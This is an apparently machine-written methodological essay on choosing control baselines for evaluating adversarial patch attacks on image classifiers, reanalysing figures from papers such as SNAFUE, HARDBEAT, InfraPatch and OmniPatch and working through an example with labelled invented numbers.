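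The grey background helps separate the first two explanations, because it removes the dog without changing the size of the toaster. The experimenter should also run the grey image without a picture, because classifiers respond to plain colours too. Another test is to shrink the picture to 56 pixels, enlarge it back to 224 and show it alone. If the classifier still recognises the blurred toaster, lost detail isn't the reason for the low score. Enlarging the patch doesn't separate the explanations, because a larger patch both shows more of the toaster and covers more of the dog.

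Mistakes in the code can be hard to notice because they give believable results. If the code looks up the confidence of an unrelated class, the average over many random targets will be about 0.001, which is also what a harmless picture would give. Other mistakes include colour values on the wrong scale, colour channels in the wrong order, and a mask that leaves the patch invisible. Looking at a few saved patched images catches some of these. In the experiment by Casper and colleagues, many attack patches scored well on the same ResNet50, so the network was probably working. However, a mistake in loading or resizing the natural pictures would have affected only the two baselines.

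An attack patch can also score near zero because it doesn't transfer to a new classifier, as may have happened with the *ImageNet-Patch* patches on adversarially trained models.

### A baseline at the floor cannot rank strong attacks

Once these checks rule out mistakes, a natural baseline of 0.0024 is good evidence that an attack with a mean of 0.6 does more than an ordinary picture of the same size. But an attack with a mean of 0.05 would pass the same test. The baseline is so close to zero that almost any patch with a noticeable effect will beat it, a problem known as a floor effect.

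A near-zero baseline doesn't help decide which of two strong attacks is better. Attacks with mean target confidences of 0.6 and 0.8 beat the resized pictures by 0.5976 and 0.7976. Subtracting the same number from both scores, or dividing both by it, can't change their order. The seven methods that Casper and colleagues compare would therefore rank the same if the baseline were 0.0018 or zero.

A baseline can change a ranking only if it differs between the attacks. Suppose attack A reaches 0.80 for "baseball" and attack B reaches 0.60 for "volcano". If an ordinary picture of a baseball scores 0.50 and one of a volcano scores 0.05, subtracting these baselines leaves 0.30 for A and 0.55 for B, so B improves more on an ordinary picture of its target class. If the two pictures instead score 0.004 and 0.0005, the results are 0.796 and 0.5995, almost the same as the raw scores. The baseball picture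 may still be much easier to recognise than the volcano, but the difference between their scores is too small to affect the ranking.

The floor also makes it hard to compare the two natural baselines. The difference between 0.0024 and 0.0018 might mean that a small whole object works better than a piece of a larger one, or it might come from a handful of images. Finding out which works better, or how much an attack gains over either, requires testing at patch sizes where the ordinary pictures succeed on a fair share of the images.

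## When can ordinary pictures of the target class beat the attack?

In one large ImageNet experiment, centre crops of target-class images scored higher than the attack. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) reports the experiment, which tested a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). SNAFUE is a copy/paste attack, so its patches are natural images too. It searches a large collection for images that cause a particular mistake when pasted in, without optimising their pixels. The aim is to find errors that a person can describe, such as the network misclassifying an envelope as a carton when there is a cat in the picture.

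These patches are less universal than the ones discussed so far, because each only has to work on photographs of one class, the source class.

### How the search works

For each pair of a source class and a target class, SNAFUE goes through four steps:

1. It trains synthetic patches with an image generator. The optimisation looks for patches that turn any photograph of the source class into the target class, wherever they land. By default the program trains 30 and keeps the ten most effective.
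2. It looks for natural images that resemble the synthetic patches inside the network. The attacked network, a ResNet18, represents each image by 512 activations in its second-to-last layer, and the program compares these numbers for every natural image and every synthetic patch.
3. It drops every natural image for which the target class is among the network's top ten predictions, and keeps the 300 most similar images that remain.
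4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into the 50 source-class photographs in ImageNet's validation set, and keeps the ten that raise the target confidence most.

The measure in the second step is cosine similarity, which for two lists of activations $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The similarity equals 1 when the activations are in the same proportions. Before comparing them, the program gives less weight to activations that vary a lot between the synthetic patches, and more weight to the synthetic patches that raised the target confidence most. The last layer computes its logits from these activations, so similar images should get similar logits when each is the whole input. A patch pasted into a photograph shares the image with another object, so the similarity only suggests that the patch might work, and the fourth step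 tests whether it does.

The search takes little compute because the program calculates the natural images' activations once and reuses them for every pair. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell report a collection of 265,457 images, but the parts they list add up to 245,457.

These success rates subtract the rate at which the network chooses the target class without a patch, which matters when the source and target classes are similar. If the network already labels 20 percent of the source photographs as the target class, a patch has to raise that to 70 percent to count as 50 percent successful.

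### The result for similar classes

To find similar classes, they measured how much confidence the network gave to each wrong class on photographs of every ImageNet class. They then attacked each of the 1,000 classes, using the five wrong classes with the highest confidence as targets. Ten natural patches for each of the 5,000 pairs made 50,000 patches.

Of these patches, 3,451, or 6.9 percent, were at least 50 percent successful. The control patches, which were cut from the centre of target-class images and screened at the same ratio, had a reported success rate of 10.4 percent.

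The two percentages probably use the same criterion, since the paper compares them directly, but the sentence about the control doesn't repeat the 50 percent threshold. If "success rate" means what it usually does in the paper, 10.4 percent is instead the average over all the crops. In that case, anywhere from none to about 21 percent of the crops could have reached the threshold, assuming that no crop made the target class less common, so the crops might have done worse than the attack.

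The number of crops is also missing. The validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so 300 candidates per target class would have had to come from elsewhere. Keeping one crop in 30 would also match the ratio.

If the criterion is the same and the control covered as many pairs, chance doesn't explain the 3.5-point gap. The gap is about six times its standard error, even if we count the ten patches of each pair as one observation.

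The successes were concentrated in a minority of pairs. The best patch reached the threshold in 963 of the 5,000 pairs, which is 19.3 percent, though the paper reports 19.5. If "best" means the highest success rate, all 3,451 successful patches belong to those 963 pairs, an average of 3.6 of the ten patches per pair. If the successes had been spread at random across all 50,000 patches, about half of the pairs would have had at least one. The choice of classes therefore seems to matter a great deal, even among pairs that the network already confuses.

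In all but one of the paper's 5,000 pairs, at least one natural patch caused at least one photograph to be classified as the target class. This figure is more striking but much weaker evidence, because each pair had 500 chances to succeed, with ten patches on 50 photographs. If each chance had an independent 2 percent probability of success, we'd expect nearly every pair to have at least one. There is no corresponding figure for the centre crops.

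### Why the crops had an advantage

The third step of the search removes images that the network associates with the target class. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell mention no such filter for the centre crops, which come from photographs of that class. If the task is to make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African elephant, the control can paste in an African elephant. The attack has to find something else that works, such as the blue objects that Casper and colleagues had found by hand for this pair in their earlier paper.

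The filter isn't perfect, so the attack sometimes gets a little of the same help. A follow-up paper, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023), describes a search for patches that make a classifier mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants. The search returned pictures of African elephants, which had passed the filter despite resembling the target.

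The centre crops are a demanding reference because they measure what an attacker could achieve by openly showing the network the target class. The 2022 paper calls them a "nonadversarial control", which could suggest a placebo, but they contain a picture of the target, the most obvious active ingredient in a targeted attack. A blank patch, which leaves that picture out, is much closer to a placebo.

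The comparison is also between two kinds of natural image, so the result isn't evidence that an ordinary picture can beat an optimised patch. The paper describes the synthetic patches from the first step as "generally highly successful" and plots their scores without giving an average.

If the percentages are comparable, SNAFUE is worse at getting the target class predicted than pasting in a crop of the target. An attacker who only cares about the prediction should therefore use the crop. But someone diagnosing the network learns little from the crop, because it's no surprise that a picture containing an African elephant can get the label "African elephant".

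In the 2023 follow-up, Casper, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet50 to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada", an insect. They then showed people ten images that SNAFUE had found for this target class and asked which of eight options the images resembled. The fork was chosen by 71 percent, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Centre crops of cicada photographs would have shown cicadas, so nobody could have worked out from them that forks triggered the label.

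Over all 12 implanted flaws, participants chose correctly 39 percent of the time with SNAFUE's images. That is well above guessing but far from reliable, and implanted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Multiple-choice questions can also overstate how well a method works if its images only look more like the right answer than like the others.

The attack may have lost partly because its search misses good patches. In the 2022 paper, the researchers implanted four flaws in the ResNet18, each triggered by a small picture pasted into photographs of one class. Every trigger made the network predict the target class on at least 92 percent of those photographs. The researchers added the four triggers to the collection of natural images and ran the search. It ranked the clownfish trigger 63rd by similarity, the strawberry 2,592nd, the green star 2,899th and the smiley face 36,106th.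 The program tested only the top 300 images on photographs, so it never tried the last three triggers. Similar misses could have lowered the 6.9 percent, although nobody knows how many equally strong patches exist for a network without implanted flaws.

### What keeping the best 10 of 300 does to a score

Screening raises a score in two ways. It finds patches that really are better, which is a legitimate advantage if an attacker can also test many patches. It also favours patches that scored well by chance.

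Suppose 300 patches all have a true success rate of 10 percent, and an experimenter tests each one on 50 photographs. By chance, some will succeed on two or three photographs and others on nine or ten. If the experimenter keeps the ten patches with the highest scores, they will average about 20 percent on these photographs but only 10 percent on new ones.

A threshold can make this worse. If every patch has a true success rate of 40 percent, each has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding on at least 25 of the 50 photographs. About 29 of the 300 will do so, enough to fill the ten places. The experimenter would then report that all ten patches succeed at least 50 percent of the time, when their true rate is 40 percent. Patches with a true rate of 10 percent would almost never pass, so luck alone is unlikely to make patches that hardly work look successful.

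Testing the chosen patches on new photographs would remove the bias from selecting patches that scored well by chance. SNAFUE's screening uses all 50 validation photographs of the source class, and the reported averages also cover 50 source images, so they are probably the same ones. The paper doesn't mention a separate set for the final scores. The program selects patches by the gain in target confidence, while the paper reports success rates, but a patch that scores well by chance on one measure will usually do so on the other.

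Screening both sides at the same ratio makes the comparison fairer, but it can still help one side more if that side's scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1 in 30 candidates will average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. For two sets of candidates that both average 10 percent, with standard deviations of 3 and 15 points, the patches kept will average about 17 and 43 percent. SNAFUE's 300 candidates all resemble the same few synthetic patches, while centre crops can show anything from a clear view of the object to a piece of background. The crops may therefore have gained more from screening, but testing this would require the scores of the rejected candidates.

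Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell measured how screening affects SNAFUE's results. On 100 random class pairs, the ten best natural patches did better as the number of candidates increased. Varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference. The paper doesn't report a run with random natural images in place of the similar ones, put through the same filter and screening. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 6.9 percent comes from the search by activations and how much from testing 300 pictures per pair.

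Choosing the source images has a similar effect. For their hand-designed copy/paste attacks, Casper and colleagues show the six photographs out of 50 on which each patch raised the target confidence most. In another example from that paper, pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee changed the prediction from "bee" at 55 percent confidence to "fly" at 97 percent. When Casper, Li and colleagues later ran SNAFUE for the same pair of classes, its ten patches had an average success rate of 25 percent across bee photographs. They also repeated eight other attacks from earlier papers. Of these nine attacks, the six that had to work on a whole class averaged between 24 and 41 percent, while the three that only had to work on a single photograph averaged between 67 and 93 percent. The classes differ too, so this isn't a clean test, but an attack that can adapt to one photograph clearly has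 an easier task.

### Clothing and traffic

SNAFUE did far worse when the classes were unrelated. To study how a car's vision system might fail to notice a pedestrian, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell used ten clothing classes as sources and ten traffic-related classes as targets. Only one of the 1,000 natural patches for these 100 pairs was at least 50 percent successful, while the synthetic patches usually were.

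The one success was with the pair "suit" and "traffic light", where the natural patches tended to show orange circles. Even for that pair, the ten natural patches averaged 22.6 percent, compared with 99.2 percent for the synthetic ones. Natural patches did better by a looser criterion, with 54 percent of them working on at least one photograph.

The researchers conclude that either SNAFUE or copy/paste attacks in general have trouble with unrelated classes. For this test, the paper reports no control using centre crops of traffic lights and fire engines, which could have helped to decide between these explanations. If the crops had also failed, natural patches of this size might be too weak to make the classifier label a suit as a traffic light. If the crops had often succeeded, the size would be sufficient, and the problem would be the search or the ban on target-class content.

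### Why were centre crops so much weaker in the earlier paper?

In the earlier paper by Casper and colleagues, centre crops of the target class had a mean target confidence of only 0.0018. How can almost the same kind of control score near zero in one paper and beat the attack in the next? The two experiments differ in at least five ways:

| | Earlier paper | SNAFUE paper | Evidence that the difference matters |
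|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Random targets | The five classes most confused with the source | Strong for SNAFUE's patches, none for the crops |
| Patch area | 6.25% of the image | 15.3% | None for these crops |
| Network | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | None |
| Measure | Mean target confidence | Probably the share of patches with at least 50% success | Arithmetic only |
| Screening of the crops | None mentioned | Same ratio as the attack, one in 30 | Measured for SNAFUE's patches, not for the crops |

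Class similarity is the most likely of these to have a large effect. Suppose a crop multiplies the odds of the target class by 20 by raising the target's logit by 3 and leaving the other logits unchanged. On a photograph of an unrelated object, the target confidence might rise from 0.00025 to 0.005. On a photograph of a similar object, it might rise from 0.10 to 0.69, which would change the prediction. Subtracting the unpatched success rate doesn't correct for the different starting points, because a photograph with a target confidence of 0.10 usually counts as a failure before the patch, just like one with 0.00025.

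The clothing experiment supports this explanation. It used the same network, patch size, measure and screening as for the similar classes, but the share of successful patches fell from 6.9 to 0.1 percent. However, a filter had excluded patches with target-class content. The success rate of crops that clearly show the target might fall less when the classes are unrelated.

The larger patches in the SNAFUE paper should help too. They are 100 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, or 39 percent of its width, compared with 25 percent in the earlier paper. But neither paper tests its crops at a second size. The change from a ResNet50 to a smaller ResNet18 could have shifted the result in either direction.

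The difference in measures alone can't explain the contrast. If 10.4 percent of the crops succeeded on at least half of their photographs, the target class was the top prediction on at least 5.2 percent of the patched images. For the mean target confidence to be 0.0018, those top predictions would need an average confidence below 0.035, which is implausibly low for a classifier on photographs.

Screening makes the two results easier to reconcile. Keeping one crop in 30 can multiply the share of successful crops by at most 30, so 10.4 percent after screening could come from as little as 0.35 percent before it. If those few crops succeeded on half of their photographs with a confidence of 0.5, they would contribute only about 0.0009 to the mean over all the crops. This is below 0.0018, so screening could explain the difference even without class similarity or patch size. But this is an extreme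 case, because it requires the successful crops to be spread so evenly that screening never discards one, whereas SNAFUE's successes were concentrated in certain pairs. The real explanation is probably a mixture of these factors, with class similarity a large part of it.

Nobody seems to have separated these causes for target-class crops. Testing the same crops on similar and random pairs, with and without screening, would answer most of the question if the experiment recorded both confidence and success.

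### Did the follow-up repeat the control?

The 2023 follow-up by Casper, Li and colleagues repeats the comparison in an appendix, apparently without a new experiment. It gives the same figures for a ResNet18: 3,451 of 50,000 patches, 10.4 percent for the crops, and 963 patches described as 19.5 percent. Its new experiments use a ResNet50 with implanted flaws and judge each method by whether people can identify the flaw, without centre crops as a control. The two papers therefore count as one measurement, on one network, of how the crops compare with SNAFUE.

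## How should baselines be chosen for a given claim?

To choose a baseline, an experimenter needs to state the claim exactly and then ask what else could have produced the same score. For example, the centre crops that outscored SNAFUE's patches are a good control for the claim that SNAFUE finds strong patches, but not for the claim that it helps people understand a network's mistakes.

### Five common claims

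| Claim | Smallest set of baselines | Other explanations they rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The patch changes the output | The same images without a patch | The classifier already gave that output |
| Its content matters, not just the area it covers | A blank patch, or a noise patch if the claim is about the optimised pattern | Any object of that size, or any busy texture, would do the same |
| It works better than a real target object | Several natural target-class patches per class | The classifier is recognising a picture of the target |
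| It works better than earlier attacks | Each rival attack with the same budget, and one control patch | The new attack had more resources, or neither attack does more than the control |
| It works when printed | Photographs of the same scenes without a patch and with a printed control | The scene, the camera or the sheet of paper caused the change |

A stronger baseline can make simpler ones unnecessary. If an attack patch beats a natural image of the target class at the same size, the area it covers can't explain its lead, so a blank patch isn't needed as well. The simpler controls become useful when the attack patch fails to beat the natural image, because they show whether the attack has any more effect than a random texture would.

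For claims about content, the best control depends on what the patch looks like. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) searched the output of an image generator for pictures of flowers that push a classifier towards a chosen class. Their controls were 256 patches of random colour and 256 ordinary flowers, each covering about 20 percent of the image in the lower right corner. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier's error rate was 21.1 percent without a patch, 24.9 percent with the colour patches and 30.5 percent with the flowers. A comparison with colour patches alone would have missed the additional errors caused by ordinary flowers.

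The optimised flowers had targeted success rates of about 94 percent, so they have more effect than ordinary flowers. But one of the target classes was "pineapple", and neither control contains a pineapple, which means the controls can't show whether an optimised flower works better than a small picture of the fruit.

When the claim is about a real target object, it also helps to report how the classifier labels the attack patch alone, as Kazoom and colleagues do. If the label is the target class, the patch isn't disguised and may simply be a better depiction of the target.

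The baseline for a printed patch's score should be a printed control, not the patch's own digital score. The difference between the patch's two scores shows how much it lost in printing, but a printed control might have lost just as much or worked nearly as well. Doan and colleagues printed their flower patches, filmed them with a phone and report that more than 90 percent of the video frames fooled the network. They report no results for printed ordinary flowers in these tests.

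### What has to match

The attack and the control should differ only in the property that the claim is about.

A patch and its baseline should match in area and shape after pasting, not just in the settings. Hu and colleagues compared their *InfraPatch* attack, which uses square grey patches, with other attacks that draw blocks, curves or grids. All had a nominal limit of about 5 percent of the image, but the other attacks' shapes could overlap or run over the edge, and then they covered less. Counting every pixel under the pasted patch, including those whose colour did not change, reveals such differences.

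The simplest way to set location, rotation and scale is to draw the random values once for each source image and reuse them in every condition. This also keeps the results paired, so an easy position helps the attack and the control equally.

A natural picture used as a control usually has to be shrunk, while the attacker may have optimised the patch at its final size. Shrinking removes fine detail, so a crude resizing method could weaken only the control. If the test also varies the size of the attack patch, the same code should resize both.

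Every condition should use the same source images, and these should not include any image used to optimise or select a patch. The selection process also has to match, because keeping the best of many candidates raises the score. Doan and colleagues kept an adversarial flower only if it passed a threshold on validation images, but their baseline is the average over all 256 ordinary flowers. A closer control would be the best ordinary flower, chosen on the same validation images and tested on new ones.

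They argue that no ordinary flower stands out, because the standard deviation of the flowers' error rates was only 0.305 points on 100 photographs and 0.378 on 1,000. The first figure can't be right, because with 100 photographs each flower's error rate is a whole percentage, and whole percentages with a mean of 24.62 have a standard deviation of at least 0.48. The published figures may be standard errors of the mean over 256 flowers, which would make the standard deviations 16 times as large. On the 1,000 photographs, that would be about 6 points, and the best of 256 flowers could reach roughly 47 percent if the rates follow a bell curve. That is far below 94 percent but also far above the average of 30.5.

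Results in physical tests also depend on the printer, paper, printed size, camera, distance, angle and lighting. If all the attack patches are photographed in the morning and all the controls in the afternoon, an effect of the light could be mistaken for an effect of the patch, so it is better to alternate them. The controls also need to cover the same range of views as the attack patches. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, the camera was 6.2 to 11.0 metres away indoors and 7.8 to 12.6 metres away outdoors, so a control filmed only from close up would not be comparable. The screen that Bagley and colleagues used removes differences in printing and placement, because the experimenter changes only the picture on it. But a screen gives off light and doesn't reproduce a printer's colours, so it can't replace paper when the claim is about printed patches.

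### A location search needs a control too

Matching becomes harder when the attacker searches for the best position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) took the ten *ImageNet-Patch* patches and pasted them into ImageNet photographs at positions two pixels apart, in three sizes. One of its measures counts an image as a failure if a ResNet-50 misclassifies it with the patch in at least one position. Among images that the network had classified correctly, the failure rates for two of the patches were:

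| Patch width | Share of the image | "Plate" patch | "Electric guitar" patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

The paper describes the smallest patch as covering about 2 percent of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2 percent.

At random positions, the largest "plate" patch fooled the same type of network on 39 percent of images, compared with 84 percent at the worst position. The paper only compares ways of placing optimised patches. It doesn't run the location search with blank, noise or natural patches, so it can't show how much of the 84 percent depends on the optimised pattern.

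The control's score at random positions can't fill this gap. Let $r$ be the average failure rate of a patch over all images and all $L$ positions, and $W$ the share of images with at least one failing position. An image with a failing position adds between $1/L$ and 1 to the average, so

$$r \le W \le \min(1, Lr)$$

A patch 50 pixels wide has 88 × 88 = 7,744 positions on this grid inside the image. If a blank patch failed at 1 percent of all positions, $W$ could be anything from 1 to 100 percent, depending on whether the failures were all in a few images or spread over all of them.

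Research on language models has the same problem with repeated attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that a 1 percent chance of success per attempt becomes a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends sampling as many responses to the unmodified requests as to the attack. For patches, neighbouring positions usually give similar results, so the experimenter can't calculate the control's score from its average and has to run the search with the control.

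A plain square might come close to the 69 percent for the 10-pixel-wide patch, because shrinking the pattern to a fifth of its width removes most of its detail. The number of images behind the table is also unclear. The design includes 1.5 million combinations of image, patch and size, but the first release holds about 100 million predictions, enough for only about 8,000 complete maps of 12,544 positions each.

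The same grey-square control would help in judging the paper's own placement method, which uses a segmentation network, a model that labels every pixel, to put the patch where an object is most likely to be. For the "plate" patch, this raised the failure rate on ResNet-50 from 39 to 46 percent. The paper's reasoning is that covering the object's pixels should hurt the classifier, and placing a grey square by the same rule would test that directly.

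The comparison would be more informative with another measure from the paper, the share of images that a patch fools at more than a fraction $q$ of positions. At $q = 0$ this is the worst-position rate, and at $q = 0.5$ it counts only images fooled at more than half of the positions. A blank patch might match the attack at $q = 0$ but fall far behind at $q = 0.5$.

### When is a rival attack the right baseline?

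A rival attack is the right comparison when the claim is about a method, such as the claim that a new optimiser finds stronger patches or needs less access to the classifier. The rival should have the same goal and restrictions as the new method. A control patch is still necessary, because the rival may not work in the new setting.

An earlier attack is a weak baseline on a network where it does no more than a random patch, as results in *OmniPatch* (2026) show. The paper tests a patch on networks that label each pixel of street scenes, and scores them by the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. On PIDNet-M, the score was 0.868 without a patch, 0.862 with either a random patch or an earlier attack's patch, and 0.739 with the new patch. The earlier patch was trained on a smaller network, PIDNet-S, where it lowered the score substantially. On PIDNet-M it did no more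 than the random patch, so beating it there means little more than beating a random patch.

Equalising budgets is difficult because attacks use different resources. Tao, An and colleagues (2023) made one of the more careful attempts in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*. Their attack, HARDBEAT, uses only the classifier's predicted class, not its probabilities. For each pair of classes, it searches for one patch that makes the classifier label images of the first class as the second. Since nobody had published an attack for this exact setting, Tao and colleagues adapted eight other attacks as baselines.

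Tao and colleagues gave most of the attacks 100 images of the source class, 50,000 queries and a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, which covers 4.79 percent of the image. On the traffic-sign data, they gave them 50 images and 25,000 queries. GRAPHITE, a competing attack, needed a fixed number of queries, so they allowed it more, at least 120,000 on average outside the traffic-sign data. The extra queries favour GRAPHITE, so they can't explain HARDBEAT's lead.

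GRAPHITE and another rival, SparseEvo, also produced patches larger than 49 pixels. Tao and colleagues cut them down for the main comparison, which could have made them less effective, but they also report results for the full-size patches. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the network VGG11, GRAPHITE's full-size patches averaged 128 pixels and exceeded 90 percent success on 4 of the 90 class pairs. SparseEvo's averaged 178 pixels and exceeded 90 percent on none. HARDBEAT's smaller patches exceeded 90 percent on 12 pairs.

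On the same photographs with a ResNet18, HARDBEAT exceeded 90 percent success on 7 pairs and 50 percent on 25. *Sparse-RS*, the strongest rival by these measures, exceeded those rates on 3 and 9. *Sparse-RS* normally uses the classifier's probabilities, which were unavailable here, so the result doesn't show that it is weaker in its usual setting.

The budget also includes tuning. Tao and colleagues chose four of HARDBEAT's settings by comparing results on what appear to be the same 90 pairs, and they describe no equivalent tuning of the rivals. This difference probably mattered little, because the rejected settings still exceeded 90 percent success on 4 to 6 pairs. Their plots of success against the number of queries are less balanced, because they cover only the 11 pairs on which HARDBEAT ended above 80 percent and omit pairs on which it did poorly.

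The comparison includes no blank, random or natural control. This matters most for the tests on two commercial services, where HARDBEAT averaged 74 percent success on both, while the rival HSJA averaged 60 percent on one and 53 percent on the other. Each attack had 10 images and 240 queries, enough for only 24 tests of a patch on all ten images. An obvious control would be to generate 24 random patches and keep the best. It might do better than one expects of a random patch, because Tao and colleagues plot the success rates of HARDBEAT's random starting patches on CIFAR-10, and some are already high.

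*InfraPatch*, by contrast, includes controls but doesn't equalise the search. Its attack always targets the label "giraffe" and uses up to 340 gradient updates for each image's patch. The three rivals search without gradients and test at most 300, 500 or 1,100 candidates. On the classifier CLIP, *InfraPatch* succeeded on 95 percent of images and the best rival on 10 percent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison of complete methods can't show whether the patch's shape or the optimiser made the difference.

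They also compared the full attack with one that optimises the patch at a single random position. The location search raised success from 88.5 to 95.2 percent on CLIP and from 75.7 to 86.0 percent on BLIP-2, a model that writes captions. But the random-position version had at most 300 updates, so some of the gain may come from the full attack's 40 extra updates.

Hu and colleagues found that unoptimised random grey patches of equal area never produced the target on any of three models, though they rightly add that the outputs may still have changed. They don't mention searching over locations for these controls, but doing so would probably have made little difference for a target as specific as "giraffe". A more demanding control would be a small grey picture of a giraffe. For one group of models, an attack succeeds if it changes the answer to "Is there a giraffe in the image?" from no to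 yes, and yes would arguably be correct with a picture of a giraffe pasted in.

### Patches, target classes and images

A targeted success rate depends on three samples: the target classes, the patches made for each class and the source images. Testing more images reduces only the uncertainty that comes from sampling the images.

Hu and colleagues report 95 percent Wilson intervals. For a success rate $\hat p$ over $n$ images, the interval is

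$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$. It works better near 0 and 100 percent than adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. For the classifier that failed on all 132 images, the simpler method would give an interval from 100 to 100 percent, while the Wilson interval runs from 97.2 to 100.

For CLIP, 157 successes on 165 images give an interval from 90.7 to 97.5 percent. This interval covers variation between images and the patches made for them, but not between target classes, because "giraffe" was the only target. With a universal patch, the same formula would also leave out variation between patches, since every image would carry the same patch.

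HARDBEAT's results show how much success rates can vary between classes. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, 7 of the 90 pairs had a success rate above 90 percent, and 30 had a rate of 10 percent or less. Taking the midpoint of each ten-point band in the published counts gives an average of about 34 percent and a standard deviation of about 30 points. Each pair's rate comes from 1,000 test images, so its standard error from the choice of images is at most 1.6 points. A study of only one pair could therefore have measured that pair's rate precisely and still been far from the average.

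Different runs of an optimiser can also produce patches of different strength, and testing a single patch can't show this variation. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) repeats the optimisation with four random seeds and reports similar results for all four on one detector.

Suppose an experiment has $C$ target classes, $P$ patches per class and $N$ source images shared by all the patches. If the sources of variation simply add up, the variance of the average is

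$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{CP} + \frac{\sigma_N^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{CPN}$$

where $\sigma_C$, $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_N$ are the standard deviations between classes, patches and images, and $\sigma_E$ covers what remains for each patched image. Take invented values of 20, 10, 15 and 40 points, with 20 classes, 3 patches per class and 500 images. The standard error is about 4.7 points. Ten times as many images would leave it at about 4.7, while twice as many classes would reduce it to 3.4.

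An easy way to account for these levels is to calculate one average per target class and treat the classes as the sample. A bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, can resample classes, patches and images together. For video, the filming session is often the right unit. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* keeps three frames per second to reduce repetition, but at that rate a ten-second clip still gives 30 frames of one patch in one scene.

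### A worked evaluation with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An experimenter wants to show that a new attack works better than both ordinary pictures of the target class and an earlier attack. They draw 20 ImageNet target classes at random and make three patches per class with each attack, without screening. For the natural control, they pick three random photographs of each class and confirm that the classifier recognises them at full size. The noise control also has three patches per class.

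Every patch covers 10 percent of the image, because a pilot test on other images showed that natural pictures sometimes succeed at that size. The experimenter pastes each patch into the same 500 new photographs, none of which shows a target class. For each photograph, the experimenter picks a random patch position and rotation and uses them in every condition. Each kind of patch gives 30,000 patched images.

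The new attack has a targeted success rate of 62.0 percent. To calculate the intervals, the experimenter subtracts the baseline's rate from the attack's rate for each class, then divides the standard deviation of the 20 differences by $\sqrt{20}$. The margin on each side is this result multiplied by 2.093, the value for a 95 percent $t$ interval with 20 classes.

| Baseline | Success rate | Attack's gain in points | Standard deviation between classes | 95% interval for the gain |
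|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.0% | 62.0 | 24 | 50.8 to 73.2 |
| Noise patch | 0.1% | 61.9 | 24 | 50.7 to 73.1 |
| Natural target-class patch | 14.0% | 48.0 | 26 | 35.8 to 60.2 |
| Earlier attack | 55.0% | 7.0 | 18 | −1.4 to 15.4 |

The interval for the earlier attack includes zero. If the experimenter had treated the 30,000 images per attack as independent, the interval would have run from 6.2 to 7.8 points, and the new attack would have looked clearly better. The wider interval allows for the possibility that 20 other classes would have favoured the earlier attack. It doesn't fully account for the choice of these 500 photographs, which all the classes share, so a bootstrap over both classes and photographs would probably give a slightly wider interval.

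The data would support this conclusion: "On this classifier, with patches covering 10 percent of the image, the attack produced the target class on 62 percent of new photographs. That was 48 points more often than ordinary pictures of the same classes (95 percent interval 36 to 60). Testing 20 classes was not enough to establish an advantage over the earlier attack." The data wouldn't support claims about printed patches, other patch sizes or other classifiers.

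### A standard set or a different one for each claim?

A fixed set of baselines would make papers easier to compare and would stop experimenters from choosing a weak control after seeing the results. *OmniPatch* comes close to this for its own field. For most of its networks, it reports the unpatched, random and earlier-attack scores beside the new one. Unpatched images, noise and natural pictures need no optimisation, so running them takes a small fraction of the computing time that most attacks need.

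But a fixed set of baselines can give false reassurance. A targeted attack will nearly always beat noise, and even a weak attack can beat a natural picture that scores close to zero. An attack disguised as a flower needs pictures of ordinary flowers as a control, which no general list would include.

The best compromise is probably a small standard set of unpatched images, a noise patch and natural target-class patches at two or more sizes, with additions for the particular claim. For HARDBEAT and *InfraPatch*, this set would have included the comparison they lacked, with an ordinary picture of the target. It wouldn't have been enough for the location benchmark, because a noise patch at random positions wouldn't have explained the 84 percent.
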